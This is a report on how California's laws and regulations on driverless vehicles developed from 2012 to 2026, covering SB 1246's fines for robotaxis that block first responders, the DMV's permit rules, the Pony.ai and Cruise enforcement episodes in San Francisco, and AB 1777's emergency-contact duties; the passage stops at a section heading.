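# How California came to fine robotaxi companies for blocking first responders: the laws and regulations from 2012 to 2026

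## Who regulates driverless cars in California, and what was signed in 2026

Senate Bill 1246 is a California law about driverless commercial vehicles that get in the way of police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, the last day for a decision according to Streetsblog California's *Legislative update on to the governors desk* (2026). State Senator Dave Cortese authored the bill, which is now Chapter 1021 of the Statutes of 2026. It will most affect companies that run robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers, but it also covers delivery vehicles.

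If a driverless commercial vehicle obstructs or interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician, the city or county can sue. A court can then impose a civil (non-criminal) penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle.

SB 1246 is a statute, and its penalty will not take effect until 1 July 2028. Moon (2026), in the Engadget article *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*, called the measure California's "new rule", which a reader could easily take to mean a regulation that already binds the companies. IBTimes UK did put the year in its headline, *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority told residents to expect the law in July 2028 in *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

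California law rarely uses the word "robotaxi". It uses "autonomous vehicle" (AV), which covers Levels 3, 4 and 5 on the driving automation scale of the engineering body SAE International. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 car can drive without a person's help within set limits, and a Level 5 car can do so without those limits. This report concerns cars running with no human driver inside. The legal duties fall on the "manufacturer", a term that includes a company that fits its own self-driving equipment to another company's finished cars.

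### The Legislature, two agencies and the cities

The state holds almost all the power to regulate autonomous vehicles (AVs) in California. The Legislature writes the Vehicle Code, and the other AV rules are based on section 38750 of that code. The section lets companies test AVs on public roads under certain conditions, and it bars any other use until the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has approved an application from the manufacturer.

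The DMV controls whether a driverless car may be on the road. It issues testing permits and deployment permits, which allow operation beyond testing, including commercial service. It also writes the safety regulations that permit holders must follow. According to a July 2026 bill analysis, the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the department must approve a deployment application once it finds that the vehicles are safe for public roads and the applicant has met every requirement, so it can't refuse one because a city wants fewer robotaxis.

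A company that wants to carry paying passengers must first get a DMV permit and then a second approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The CPUC regulates robotaxi companies under an older body of law on "charter-party carriers", businesses that transport people by motor vehicle for money. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance counted three companies with a DMV deployment permit and only one with CPUC authority for commercial deployment. Companies send the CPUC quarterly data on trips, wheelchair-accessible rides, mileage and service to disadvantaged communities, and they file a passenger safety plan. The CPUC has no jurisdiction over freight or deliveries.

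Cities and counties run most of the police and fire services that have to deal with a stalled robotaxi, but they do not license AVs. In 2024 Cortese tried to change this with Senate Bill 915, which would have required an AV passenger service to get local authorization before operating in a city. The bill did not get past the Assembly Transportation Committee. SB 1246 gives cities a right to sue but does not change who licenses AVs. In its opening findings, the Legislature describes vehicle safety and traffic control as matters of traditional state power.

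How new that right is depends on the vehicle. According to the committee's analysis, city attorneys, district attorneys and the Attorney General could already bring cases over violations of law connected with a charter-party carrier's passenger trips, and breaking the carrier law or the CPUC's orders is a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to three months in jail, or both. The committee's staff thought robust enforcement options already existed for robotaxis. That seems a little overstated, because the older power depends on a transaction involving the transport of passengers, and it is not obvious that this covers an empty car stalled between rides. For delivery vehicles, which the CPUC does not regulate, the staff thought local enforcement might be unprecedented.

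In the findings of SB 1246, the Legislature acknowledges that the DMV and the CPUC each have specific mandates, but that neither is responsible for balancing all the public interests that AVs affect (GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026).

### Statutes, regulations and permit conditions

Reporters often confuse statutes and regulations. Moon called a statute a rule, while *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, published on Officer.com in May 2026, listed the contents of new DMV regulations as "laws". The mistake is understandable because regulations have legal force, but the distinction determines who can change a duty and what happens to a company that ignores it.

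A statute is a bill that has passed both houses of the Legislature and become law, usually with the governor's signature. Only another statute or, in some cases, a public vote can change it. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under authority granted by a statute. Section 38750 requires the DMV to adopt regulations on AV applications, testing, equipment and performance. The department can revise these regulations without new legislation, as long as they stay within the statute. A permit condition binds only one permit holder, for instance by confining its cars to particular roads, hours or weather. The approved set of such limits is called the vehicle's operational design domain.

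A regulator would normally punish a breach of a regulation or permit condition by restricting or revoking the permit. Staff of the Assembly Transportation Committee later wrote that suspending or revoking a permit was the only tool available in the summer of 2023, when robotaxis operated by Cruise were blocking emergency crews. A regulator with only that drastic option may well hesitate to use it over a single blocked fire engine. The legislature can create smaller penalties by statute. SB 1246 sets a monetary penalty for each incident and lets someone other than the regulator decide whether to pursue it.

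A bill that a California governor signs usually takes effect on 1 January of the following year, unless it is an urgency measure or sets its own date, according to GovBuddy. SB 1246 sets an operative date of 1 July 2028 for all its new duties, so they become binding 21 months after the governor signed the bill.

The current version of Section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, which contains the emergency-contact duties introduced by Assembly Bill 1777 of 2024, stays in force until 1 July 2028, when a longer version replaces it. The DMV has until the same day to adopt guidelines on how quickly technicians should reach a scene. So if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance in the spring of 2027, its manufacturer will owe nothing under SB 1246.

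### What a human driver has to do

Ordinary drivers have had duties around emergencies for decades. Much of the law on driverless cars is meant to get the same results without a driver.

Vehicle Code section 21806, as reproduced on Public.Law, requires drivers to give way when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren sounding and a red light showing. They must pull over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stay there until the vehicle has passed. A driver in a reserved lane, such as a bus lane, must leave it as soon as that is reasonably safe. A traffic officer can order otherwise.

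Vehicle Code section 21707 bars ordinary vehicles from any block where a fire department vehicle has responded to an emergency. If the nearest intersection is more than 300 feet from the emergency, the ban covers only the area within 300 feet. A firefighter or police officer can direct a vehicle through, and the ban lasts until the fire official in charge indicates that the emergency is over. Section 21708 forbids driving over a fire hose unless ramps or similar devices protect it.

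Two more sections make it unlawful to willfully disobey a lawful order, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. Section 2800 covers orders from uniformed peace officers carrying out duties under the code, and section 2801 covers orders from firefighters who are wearing their badge or insignia and protecting their crew and equipment. FindLaw dates the current text of section 2801 and the two fire-scene sections to 1959.

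A driverless car can detect a siren and pull over, and its maker can program it to avoid hoses, but duties that depend on communication are harder for software to meet. A vehicle may enter a fire block if a firefighter directs it in, and the duty to pull right does not apply when a traffic officer directs otherwise. Both rules assume a driver who can understand a shout or a hand signal that no programmer foresaw. Sections 2800 and 2801 are even harder to apply to a driverless car because they punish only willful disobedience, and when a car fails to recognize a gesture, it is hard to identify anyone who refused to obey.

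The ticketing procedure is even more plainly written for a human driver. In California, a traffic ticket is formally a way of releasing someone from arrest. The officer writes the person's name and address on a notice to appear in court (Vehicle Code section 40500, reproduced by FindLaw). To be released, the person signs a promise to appear, and Vehicle Code section 40504 allows the officer to take a thumbprint from anyone without satisfactory identification. For an infraction, the lowest grade of offense, the officer asks for a driver's license and the same signature (Penal Code section 853.5, in Code Publishing's version).

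A driverless car has no driver to show a license or give a thumbprint, but some traffic laws, as written, can still apply to its manufacturer. The ban on crossing fire hoses applies to any "person", which in the Vehicle Code includes corporations, and the fire-block rule applies to motor vehicles without mentioning a driver. Until July 2026, however, officers had no procedure for writing up a driverless car's alleged violation. Since then, AB 1777 has let them do so on a form addressed to the manufacturer, though the form itself carries no fine.

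A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station has no driver to put it in neutral and steer while others push, so someone from elsewhere has to move it.

### How a robotaxi gets human help

Suppose a robotaxi turns into a street where firefighters have laid hose, and stops in front of their engine because its software cannot find a way forward. SB 1246 defines three kinds of people who can help: the remote assistant, the remote driver and the local incident technician.

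A remote assistant is a person elsewhere who gives the car information, advice or a revised goal. The assistant might confirm that the street is closed and send the car back the way it came, but the software still does all the driving. An assistant can also alert the system that it needs to fall back to a "minimal risk condition", which often means stopping. Stopping may be the most cautious choice for the passengers, but it can also block an ambulance.

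A remote driver, by contrast, steers, brakes, accelerates or shifts gear in real time, taking over some or all of the driving that the software can no longer do. The job depends on a fast connection because any lag delays braking. The Legislature cited the risk of such delays as its reason for wanting remote staff inside the United States. Early drafts of SB 1246 treated the two remote jobs alike, and the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the tasks are vastly different. The objection was reasonable. Under the law that Newsom signed, only remote drivers must be in the country and hold a license valid for driving in California.

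Remote help of either kind needs a working link to the car, and without one somebody has to go to the car. The new version of section 38751 requires manufacturers to have enough staff for an immediate remote response, but makes an exception when a wider telecommunications failure outside the manufacturer's direct control compromises the car's cellular connection.

Local incident technicians go to the scene on the manufacturer's behalf. SB 1246 requires them to have both the authority to coordinate with emergency officials and the ability to move the vehicle by hand or tow it. They may work for the manufacturer or an outside contractor, and some will be tow truck operators. Conklin (2026), a lobbyist for the League of California Cities, which backed the bill, wrote in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law did not require AV companies to provide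 help on the scene when their vehicles crashed or blocked a road, so the job could fall to local emergency crews. The 30-minute period in the new penalty starts when an official asks for one of these technicians.

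## The 2012 statute and the 2018 driverless rules

California's first statute on self-driving cars, Senate Bill 1298, gave companies no duties toward police or fire crews. State Senator Alex Padilla wrote it, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 25 September 2012 at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, according to Automotive Fleet (2012). Google's test cars had covered hundreds of thousands of miles by then. The California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012) records 74 votes for the bill in the Assembly and a final Senate vote of 33 to 0.

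Before *SB 1298* (2012), California neither banned nor specifically regulated self-driving cars. The California Legislature wrote in the bill's opening findings that companies had already operated such cars safely on the state's roads, and that it wanted to set safety rules without interrupting that work.

### What Senate Bill 1298 allowed

The 2012 statute added section 38750 to the Vehicle Code. It let a manufacturer test autonomous vehicles on public roads if it had $5 million in insurance or an equivalent and its own employees, contractors or designees operated the vehicles. A licensed driver had to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and be able to take over immediately.

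To apply for any other use, the manufacturer had to certify, among other things, that the operator could easily switch the technology off and that the car would store its sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. If the technology failed, the car had to alert the operator, and if the operator did not take over, the car had to be able to come to a complete stop. The Legislature did not specify where the car should stop, which made little difference while a driver was inside.

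The Legislature gave the DMV until 1 January 2015 to adopt the required regulations, which had to include any standards it thought necessary for safety, "with or without the presence of a driver". For driverless cars, the DMV had to hold public hearings and could impose extra requirements. The Legislature also listed some subjects that the DMV might regulate. The list included the total number of AVs on the road and the suspension, revocation or denial of permits, but not fines.

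### Who operates an empty car

SB 1298 defines the "operator" of an AV as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". The person who engages it could be a passenger who presses a start button, an employee in a control room, or even the company, since the Vehicle Code counts corporations as persons.

The DMV's later regulations narrowed down who the operator could be. They describe a passenger as someone who may summon the car or enter a destination but does not engage the technology. A "remote operator" is a licensed person outside the driver's seat who "engages and monitors" the vehicle. That wording is close to the statute's and suggests that the operator of a driverless test car is normally an employee at a desk. It is less clear who the operator is when a customer taps an app and software sends the car.

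The definition of "operator" applies only within the Vehicle Code's division on AVs, so it does not make a remote employee the "driver" who must sign a traffic ticket. SB 1298 also attaches no penalty to being the operator. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) amended section 38750 but kept the definition.

### From test drivers to driverless cars

The DMV first wrote rules for testing cars that had a driver. It filed them on 19 May 2014, and they took effect on 16 September, according to the history notes in the California DMV's *California Code of Regulations*. A testing permit cost $150 and lasted a year, according to the text that Autoblog (2014) published. The test driver had to obey the whole Vehicle Code even while the software was driving, so a firefighter could tell the driver to move a car that was in the way.

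In March 2017 the California DMV proposed rules for cars with nobody inside. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) explains that the agency had considered banning driverless tests, but decided that the technology was advancing quickly and could give people new ways to get around. The agency had also considered requiring each company's cars to take a driving test run by an independent third party, but it could not devise pass/fail criteria that all the testers would use. It chose instead to rely heavily on manufacturers' own certifications.

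Nearly 100 people attended a hearing in Sacramento that April, and the DMV revised the proposal in October. The state's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews agency regulations, approved the final version on 26 February 2018. The rules took effect on 2 April, more than three years after the Legislature's deadline for deployment regulations.

The roughly 50 existing permit holders could test only with a driver, and each had to apply for a driverless permit. The DMV could begin issuing those permits on 2 April, as Occupational Health & Safety's *Driverless Vehicle Testing, Use OK in California* (2018) reported. The law firm Jones Day's *California Approves Regulations for Driverless Autonomous Vehicles* wrongly said that the existing permit holders could now test and deploy driverless cars.

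### The law enforcement interaction plan

The main provision for emergency crews was the "law enforcement interaction plan", a document explaining how to deal with the manufacturer's cars in emergencies and traffic stops. Despite its name, it was also for fire departments and ambulance crews. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which contains the 2018 rules with minor later amendments, required the plan to cover:

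- how to contact a remote operator, who had to be available whenever the car was running, including a telephone number for the manufacturer;
- where in the car to find the owner's details, registration and proof of insurance;
- how to remove the car from the roadway safely;
- how to tell whether the car was in autonomous mode and, if possible, how to disengage it;
- how to make sure that autonomous mode was really off;
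- how to handle an electric or hybrid car safely, where relevant;
- the car's operational design domain;
- any other hazards that the manufacturer thought crews should know about.

A company gave the DMV a copy of its plan when it applied for a driverless testing permit, and emailed the plan to the California Highway Patrol within ten days of approval. Other police and fire agencies near the test area got a web address where they could read it. The company had to review the plan at least once a year, but it did not have to train firefighters.

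The manufacturer had to explain how to remove its car from the roadway. The instructions were useful, but the manufacturer had no duty to send anyone to move the car, so the crew had to do it.

The October 2017 revision added the requirement that a remote operator be available at all times. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2017) said this would help police with traffic violations and accidents. The rule set no limit on how long the company could take to answer. A few minutes on the phone may be tolerable at a traffic stop, but they matter much more to a fire crew stuck behind a stalled car.

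Companies seeking a deployment permit also had to submit an interaction plan, but the DMV got the cross-reference wrong. The deployment rule refers to subdivision (f) of the testing rule, which covers training remote operators, but the plan is in subdivision (e). The mistake probably dates from the October 2017 draft, where the plan was in (f).

### The link to a remote operator

A driverless test car also needed a communication link with its remote operator. The link had to transmit the car's location and status, and let the operator and any passengers talk to each other if a failure endangered people or stopped the car from working properly. The manufacturer had to monitor the link continuously and explain to the DMV how it would do so. The DMV let companies choose the technology.

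The regulation required the voice link to provide two-way communication only with passengers, although the California DMV's March 2017 explanation said the link would let the remote operator speak with passengers "or other road users" in an emergency. A firefighter beside an empty car might therefore have had no way to speak to the operator through the link, and would have had to call the number in the interaction plan.

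Reaching the remote operator did not guarantee that the car would move, either. Under the DMV's definition, a remote operator "may" be able to drive the car or bring it to a safe stop, so a company could comply without having anyone who could steer the car remotely. The role covered both remote assistants and remote drivers, which SB 1246 now separates.

The deployment version was even looser. It required a link to the remote operator "if any" and left out the promise of continuous monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the interaction plan, which still had to explain how to reach a remote operator who was always available.

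### Notice to cities

Before testing driverless cars, a manufacturer had to certify that it had notified the local authorities in writing. The notice covered the cars' operational design domain, the roads they would use, the start date, the days and hours of testing, the number and types of vehicles, and a contact person.

Local officials had complained that companies were starting tests on their streets without telling them, so the DMV's March 2017 draft had gone further and proposed that manufacturers "coordinate" testing with them. Many commenters objected that the word was ambiguous and that the draft did not identify who should be notified. In October, the DMV replaced the requirement with a written notice and specified its contents. A city would learn where the cars were going and whom to call, but it had no power to keep them away from a fire station.

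This duty applied only to testing. The deployment rules did not require a similar notice to cities, even though commercial service would usually put more cars on their streets.

### Certifying that the cars obey traffic law

To get a deployment permit, a manufacturer had to certify that its technology was designed to detect and respond to situations on the road in compliance with the Vehicle Code and local traffic rules, except where safety required otherwise. It also had to provide software updates when those laws changed. The certification would cover the duties to pull over for a siren and keep off fire hoses, to the extent that they govern how a car drives.

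But the statement was about design, so one car's failure to pull over would not necessarily make it false. The DMV would probably have needed a pattern of failures to show that the design itself was inadequate.

Driverless testing had no equivalent certification. The DMV had exempted driverless tests from the section requiring a test driver to obey the Vehicle Code, because they had no test driver. Traffic laws still existed, but the permit rules did not require anyone to certify that a driverless test car would follow them.

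Another deployment requirement came closest to a rule about clearing the road. A manufacturer had to describe how its car would stop safely after a dangerous technology failure, including how it would move away from the travel lanes "to the extent practicable". The rules set no deadline for moving a car that stopped in a lane anyway.

### What this meant for a blocked fire engine

If a driverless car had stopped in front of a fire engine in 2019, the crew could have looked up the manufacturer's number and asked a remote operator for help, or followed the plan's instructions for moving the car. That was better than having no contact and no instructions, but the manufacturer did not have to answer within a set time or clear the lane by a deadline, and it faced no fine however long the car blocked the engine.

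The DMV might not even have heard about a car that stopped in the road. Companies with testing permits had to report collisions within ten days and file yearly reports on "disengagements", when the autonomous mode was switched off because of a failure or safety concern. A car that sat in the road with its software running did not clearly fall into either category. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, says the department had known of immobilized cars only through social media and news reports.

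### Suspension, revocation and the Pony.ai case

The DMV could suspend or revoke a driverless testing permit on grounds that included breaking section 38750 or the testing regulations, operating outside the approved domain, and any conduct it found to be "an unreasonable risk to the public". It normally had to give 15 days' notice, but had to act immediately if safety required it. The company could demand a hearing, and had to stop testing under that permit until the DMV was satisfied the company had fixed the problem.

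The DMV normally had to give 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit. It could suspend one immediately on several grounds, for instance if the manufacturer had misrepresented safety information or if the cars' performance showed they were unsafe. It could also refuse to issue or renew a permit. The regulations did not provide for cutting a company's fleet or hours as a penalty, although the 2012 statute had expressly let the DMV regulate the number of AVs on the road. The department did not add graduated sanctions until April 2026.

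The DMV first suspended a driverless testing permit in 2021. The permit belonged to Pony.ai, a Toyota-backed startup that had become the eighth company to receive one about six months earlier, according to The Robot Report. On 28 October, one of its cars was driving itself in Fremont when it turned right, then hit a center divider and a traffic sign. Nobody was hurt and no other vehicle was involved, according to the company's accident report, quoted in Insurance Journal's *California Halts Pony.Ai's Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021).

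Federal investigators later traced the crash to a software fault. According to a study quoted in the 2026 background paper, a diagnostic check could flag a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds.

On 19 November, the DMV notified Pony.ai that it was "suspending" the company's driverless permit, effective immediately, according to the department's statement reproduced in South China Morning Post's *California suspends Pony.ai's driverless testing permit after solo collision*. Pony.ai kept its separate permit for testing with safety drivers. The study also says that the DMV "swiftly revoked" Pony.ai's permit, and the committee's staff repeated this without correction.

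The DMV did revoke that second permit in May 2022, for an unrelated reason. While reviewing Pony.ai's renewal application, it found numerous violations on the safety drivers' driving records, according to a spokesperson quoted by UPI (2022). TechNode's *California revokes Pony.ai permit in blow to company's self-driving aspirations* (2022) describes the two actions in the right order. The background paper calls the first a revocation and the second a suspension, and it appears to date the second to late 2022 or later.

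Staff also wrote that the DMV had taken only two actions against AV manufacturers since it began authorizing them. That count looks too low, because Pony.ai alone accounts for two, the DMV later suspended Cruise, and CollisionWeek reported that the department had suspended another company's testing permit for failing to file its annual report. The DMV also seems to have rejected few applications for test permits. When Welsh (2022) requested all the rejected ones in *Rejected autonomous vehicle test permit applications*, the department released one document, about Pony.ai.

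The Pony.ai case shows that the DMV could halt a company's driverless tests within about three weeks of a crash in which nobody was hurt. A blocked fire engine would have been harder to act on, because a company could file its interaction plan, notify the city and keep a remote operator on duty, and its car could still hold up an engine for an hour without clearly breaking any first-responder provision. To punish the company, the DMV would probably have had to find its conduct or its cars unsafe and then take away its permission to operate.

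## San Francisco and Cruise, 2022 to 2023

On 5 April 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped in a San Francisco traffic lane and obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to a three-alarm fire. On 12 June, another Cruise car ran over a hose that firefighters were using at a fire.

In June 2022, the CPUC let Cruise start commercial service with 30 cars, which could run only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and outside the downtown core. In December, Cruise applied to serve the whole city at all hours, starting with 100 cars and adding more at its discretion. Its competitor Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, applied to run a commercial driverless service with no limit on its fleet.

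### The city's letters of January 2023

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), the San Francisco County Transportation Authority and the Mayor's Office on Disability objected to both applications. In SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), dated 25 January, they counted 92 unplanned stops that people had reported between 29 May and 31 December 2022. Some lasted a few traffic light cycles and others lasted hours. In 15% of cases, callers saw several Cruise cars blocking the road together.

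The agencies also described an incident from four days earlier. A Cruise car had driven into an area on Hayes Street where crews were fighting a fire, and was approaching their hoses. Firefighters tried to stop it, and managed to do so only when they smashed one of its front windows. (In a later filing, the city dated this to 23 January.)

The agencies wanted the CPUC to let the fleets grow in steps, for example to 100, 200 and then 400 cars. They also wanted it to keep new commercial service out of downtown and rush hour until a company had operated for several months without significant disruption. In SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), the agencies objected to approving Waymo's commercial service for nearly every street, at all hours and with an unlimited fleet, but said that they did not oppose commercial service itself. Staff of the California Assembly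 Committee on Transportation later wrote, misleadingly, that the county authority had asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request.

### What the Fire Department recorded

On 31 May 2023, San Francisco sent the CPUC a summary of 18 written reports by Fire Department staff about driverless cars that had interfered with their work (San Francisco, 2023). Most involved Cruise. On 7 August, Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson showed the commissioners a slide that put the number at 50, and told them that five more reports over the weekend had raised it to 55. By 16 August, the city put the total since April 2022 at nearly 60 (San Francisco, 2023).

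The reports fell into four main groups:

- cars that blocked the way in or out of a fire station, so that dispatchers had to send another crew from farther away;
- cars that blocked the route to an emergency, which forced fire engines to back up or go around the block;
- cars that touched or nearly touched firefighters or their equipment;
- cars that entered an emergency scene and behaved unpredictably there.

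Cruise cars ran over fire hoses at least twice. A car's wheel can drag an empty hose and sweep firefighters off their feet, or burst a full one and cut off the water. On 26 July 2023, a Cruise car drove into an active fire scene, and 30 minutes passed before remote staff directed it out.

The city's wider log listed almost 600 incidents between June 2022 and June 2023. Cruise's monthly average rose from about 14 in the last seven months of 2022 to about 38 in the first four months of 2023.

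The 600 incidents include erratic driving and illegal maneuvers that had nothing to do with emergencies. The reports came from whoever happened to call or file one, and callers could not always tell a Cruise from a Waymo. Companies did not have to report this kind of interference to state or federal regulators, so the city thought its log missed many cases. The city also lacked complete mileage figures, which the companies treated as confidential. The log is good evidence that driverless cars repeatedly got in the way of fire crews, but it can't be used to tell whether the cars were getting worse or there were just more of them.

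Under the DMV's 2018 rules, a crew with a driverless car in its way could phone the manufacturer. But Deputy Fire Chief Darius Luttropp told the CPUC that firefighters generally do not carry phones, because nobody wants to take one into water or a hazardous environment. The crew could instead talk to the company's remote staff through the car's window. Each company also had its own procedure. Nicholson said the companies had told her department how to interact with their cars without first asking how firefighters worked.

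### The companies' replies

Cruise and Waymo answered at the same meeting, recorded in the CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023). Between 1 January and 18 July 2023, Cruise counted 177 "vehicle retrieval events", in which a car got stuck and field staff had to go to it, in almost 2.1 million driverless miles in the city. Staff resolved them in 14 minutes on average. A keyword search found only two that involved San Francisco first responders, who could get around the car both times.

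Cruise also said its cars had come across emergency scenes 168,000 times in that period and had got through 98% to 99% of them without help. Remote staff resolved all but 17 of the rest. It is not clear how the 17 relate to the two cases from the keyword search. These percentages mean that Cruise cars needed a person's help at 8 to 17 emergency scenes a day on average.

Waymo reported 58 unexpected stops that ended in a retrieval between January and June, counting only trips with public riders. Its staff took about 10 minutes on average to retrieve a car. First responders were present in four cases. Two involved trees that a storm had brought down, and in the other two the responders were directing traffic. Waymo said their presence did not necessarily mean the car had impeded them. Waymo could authorize first responders to drive its cars, but Nicholson said it was not her crews' job to get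 in and take over.

The companies and the city were mostly counting different things. Julia Friedlander, a city official, said the city had recently gone through a handful of troubling incidents with the companies, and none of them counted as a retrieval or as a stop in a minimal risk condition. A car could sit at a fire scene for half an hour and be left out of Cruise's count of 177 if remote staff eventually got it moving. The companies' figures therefore don't refute the Fire Department's reports.

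They also disagreed about how much a short delay matters. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, later spoke of "a 15-minute traffic delay" in return for a large public benefit. Nicholson responded to averages of 10 or 14 minutes by saying that a fire can double in size in one minute.

### The CPUC vote of 10 August

Three days after the meeting, the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to approve both applications, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The approvals allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The CPUC (2023) explained that both companies could already offer these rides for free.

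The city expected the fares to lead to many more cars. In July, Vogt had told investors that Cruise had 390 driverless cars and would have several times that many within six months.

The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved Cruise's expansion because the company had met the existing requirements, which dated from 2020 and included no standard for how well the cars drove. The commissioners acknowledged that cars entering emergency scenes were hazardous, but they left the DMV to decide where and when the cars could drive and set no limit on the fleet. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma argued for a delay and called the finding that the companies had a good safety record "short-sighted".

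That finding rested partly on the five collisions that Cruise had reported under its CPUC deployment permit, none of which caused injuries. The city pointed out that these came from at most a tenth of Cruise's driving. Using four injury crashes from 2022, it calculated that Cruise's injury crash rate was about six times the national average, while Cruise claimed 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions. Four crashes are too few to establish whether Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers. Collision rates are also a poor measure of how often cars block fire engines, because a car that stops whenever its software can't handle a situation may avoid a crash and still hold up an ambulance.

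### Eight days in August

The next incident came on the day of the vote. Firefighters reported that a Cruise car had stopped diagonally across two lanes and interfered with a crew on an active call, according to the city's request for a rehearing (San Francisco, 2023).

On 11 August, ten Cruise cars stalled in North Beach, a neighborhood of narrow streets. Cruise first blamed a music festival more than four miles away for overloading the link between the cars and their remote staff. It later blamed interference by a pedestrian. A few days later, another Cruise car drove into wet concrete and got stuck.

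On 16 August, the city asked the CPUC to put the expansion on hold. The next day, a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire truck that was heading to an emergency with its lights and siren on, and the two collided. The crash injured the passenger in the Cruise car. (The city's filing also gives the date as 18 August, when press reports appeared.)

On 18 August, the DMV asked Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars during the day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation described this as a voluntary 50% fleet reduction. The DMV said it was still investigating and reserved the right to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits if it found an unreasonable risk to public safety.

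The cut probably reduced the number of blocked streets, but nobody could say how long it would last or what Cruise had to do to end it. The company's cars could still drive downtown at rush hour. Soon afterwards, one hit a backhoe while trying to make an illegal left turn.

The DMV had no power to order Cruise to shrink its fleet as a penalty, so it had to ask. If Cruise had refused, the department could have dropped the matter or moved to take away the company's permits. Cruise probably agreed because it knew it could lose them.

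The CPUC had more options. In *Resolution TL-19144*, which covered Waymo, the commissioners noted that they could modify an authorization as well as suspend or revoke it. The city argued that they could have limited operating hours or fleet sizes, or at least required companies to report blocking emergency crews. That seems right, so the lack of a middle option was partly the commissioners' choice.

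### The collision of 2 October

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact sent the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

The dispute that followed was largely about a video of the crash. According to the Assembly committee's account, Cruise was accused of misrepresenting the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Misrepresenting safety information was a ground for immediate suspension, so the accusation mattered legally as well as for Cruise's reputation.

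The DMV then suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, although the committee's staff wrote "revoked" in one passage and "suspended" in another. Cruise never got the permits back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

Cruise lost its driverless permits after a crash with a pedestrian and a dispute over what it had disclosed. Blocking fire engines had led only to the voluntary fleet cut. It is unclear whether the DMV would ever have suspended Cruise for obstructing emergency crews alone.

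### Nobody to cite

The police had even fewer options than the DMV. Cruise had told the CPUC that local officials could cite its cars for non-moving violations. CPUC staff wrote in a draft of the August resolution that cities and local police could enforce the Vehicle Code. San Francisco called this a clear error.

Officers can leave a parking ticket on the windshield, and red-light camera tickets can be mailed, but tickets for other moving violations generally need a driver's signature. An officer could therefore ticket an empty Cruise car for stopping illegally in a bus lane, but not for driving over a fire hose, which is much more dangerous.

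A human driver who keeps breaking traffic laws can also lose their license. The city complained that moving violations had no similar consequence for Cruise, and said Cruise's cars had committed enough of them to stop any teenager from getting a license. It also argued that one car's error counts for more than one person's, because Cruise's cars generally ran the same driving system. If 200 cars would have made the same mistake, the city thought that mistake could reasonably count as 200 violations.

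The CPUC requires passenger carriers to obey the Vehicle Code, so it could have treated a violation, such as crushing a fire hose, as a breach of Cruise's authorization. But an officer who saw the violation could only report it and hope that a regulator would act.

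## Assembly Bill 1777 of 2024

Assembly Bill 1777 was the first California statute to set deadlines for robotaxi companies to answer police and fire crews. Assemblymember Phil Ting of San Francisco wrote it, and Governor Newsom signed it on 27 September 2024 as Chapter 682. Its emergency duties took effect on 1 July 2026 and apply only to vehicles running with no human operator inside.

The duties are in section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, and the notice that police can issue to a manufacturer is in section 38752. A June 2026 Assembly committee analysis of SB 1246 mistakenly cites the duties as section 38750(i). In the act that the Legislature passed, section 38750(i) requires certain new AVs to be zero-emission vehicles from 2030.

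### Reaching a person within 30 seconds

A manufacturer must run a dedicated telephone line for emergency response officials whenever one of its driverless vehicles is on a public road. The line must be free for public agencies. A remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds and have "situational awareness" of all the vehicles, though the Legislature did not define that term. The manufacturer must also continuously monitor each vehicle's status.

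Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach a remote operator within 30 seconds of asking. Firefighters, who generally do not carry phones, can now use this device to contact the company.

Emergency response officials include dispatchers, peace officers and first responders, and the list is open-ended. However they make contact, the remote operator must be able to immobilize the vehicle, let the official move it, or cause it to move as the official directs. Because the provision says "or", a company could argue that it needs only one of these abilities, and that holding a car still is enough. That would not help a fire crew stuck behind the car. It seems more sensible to read the provision as requiring all three, so that the operator can do whatever the emergency calls for.

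### Moving the car by hand

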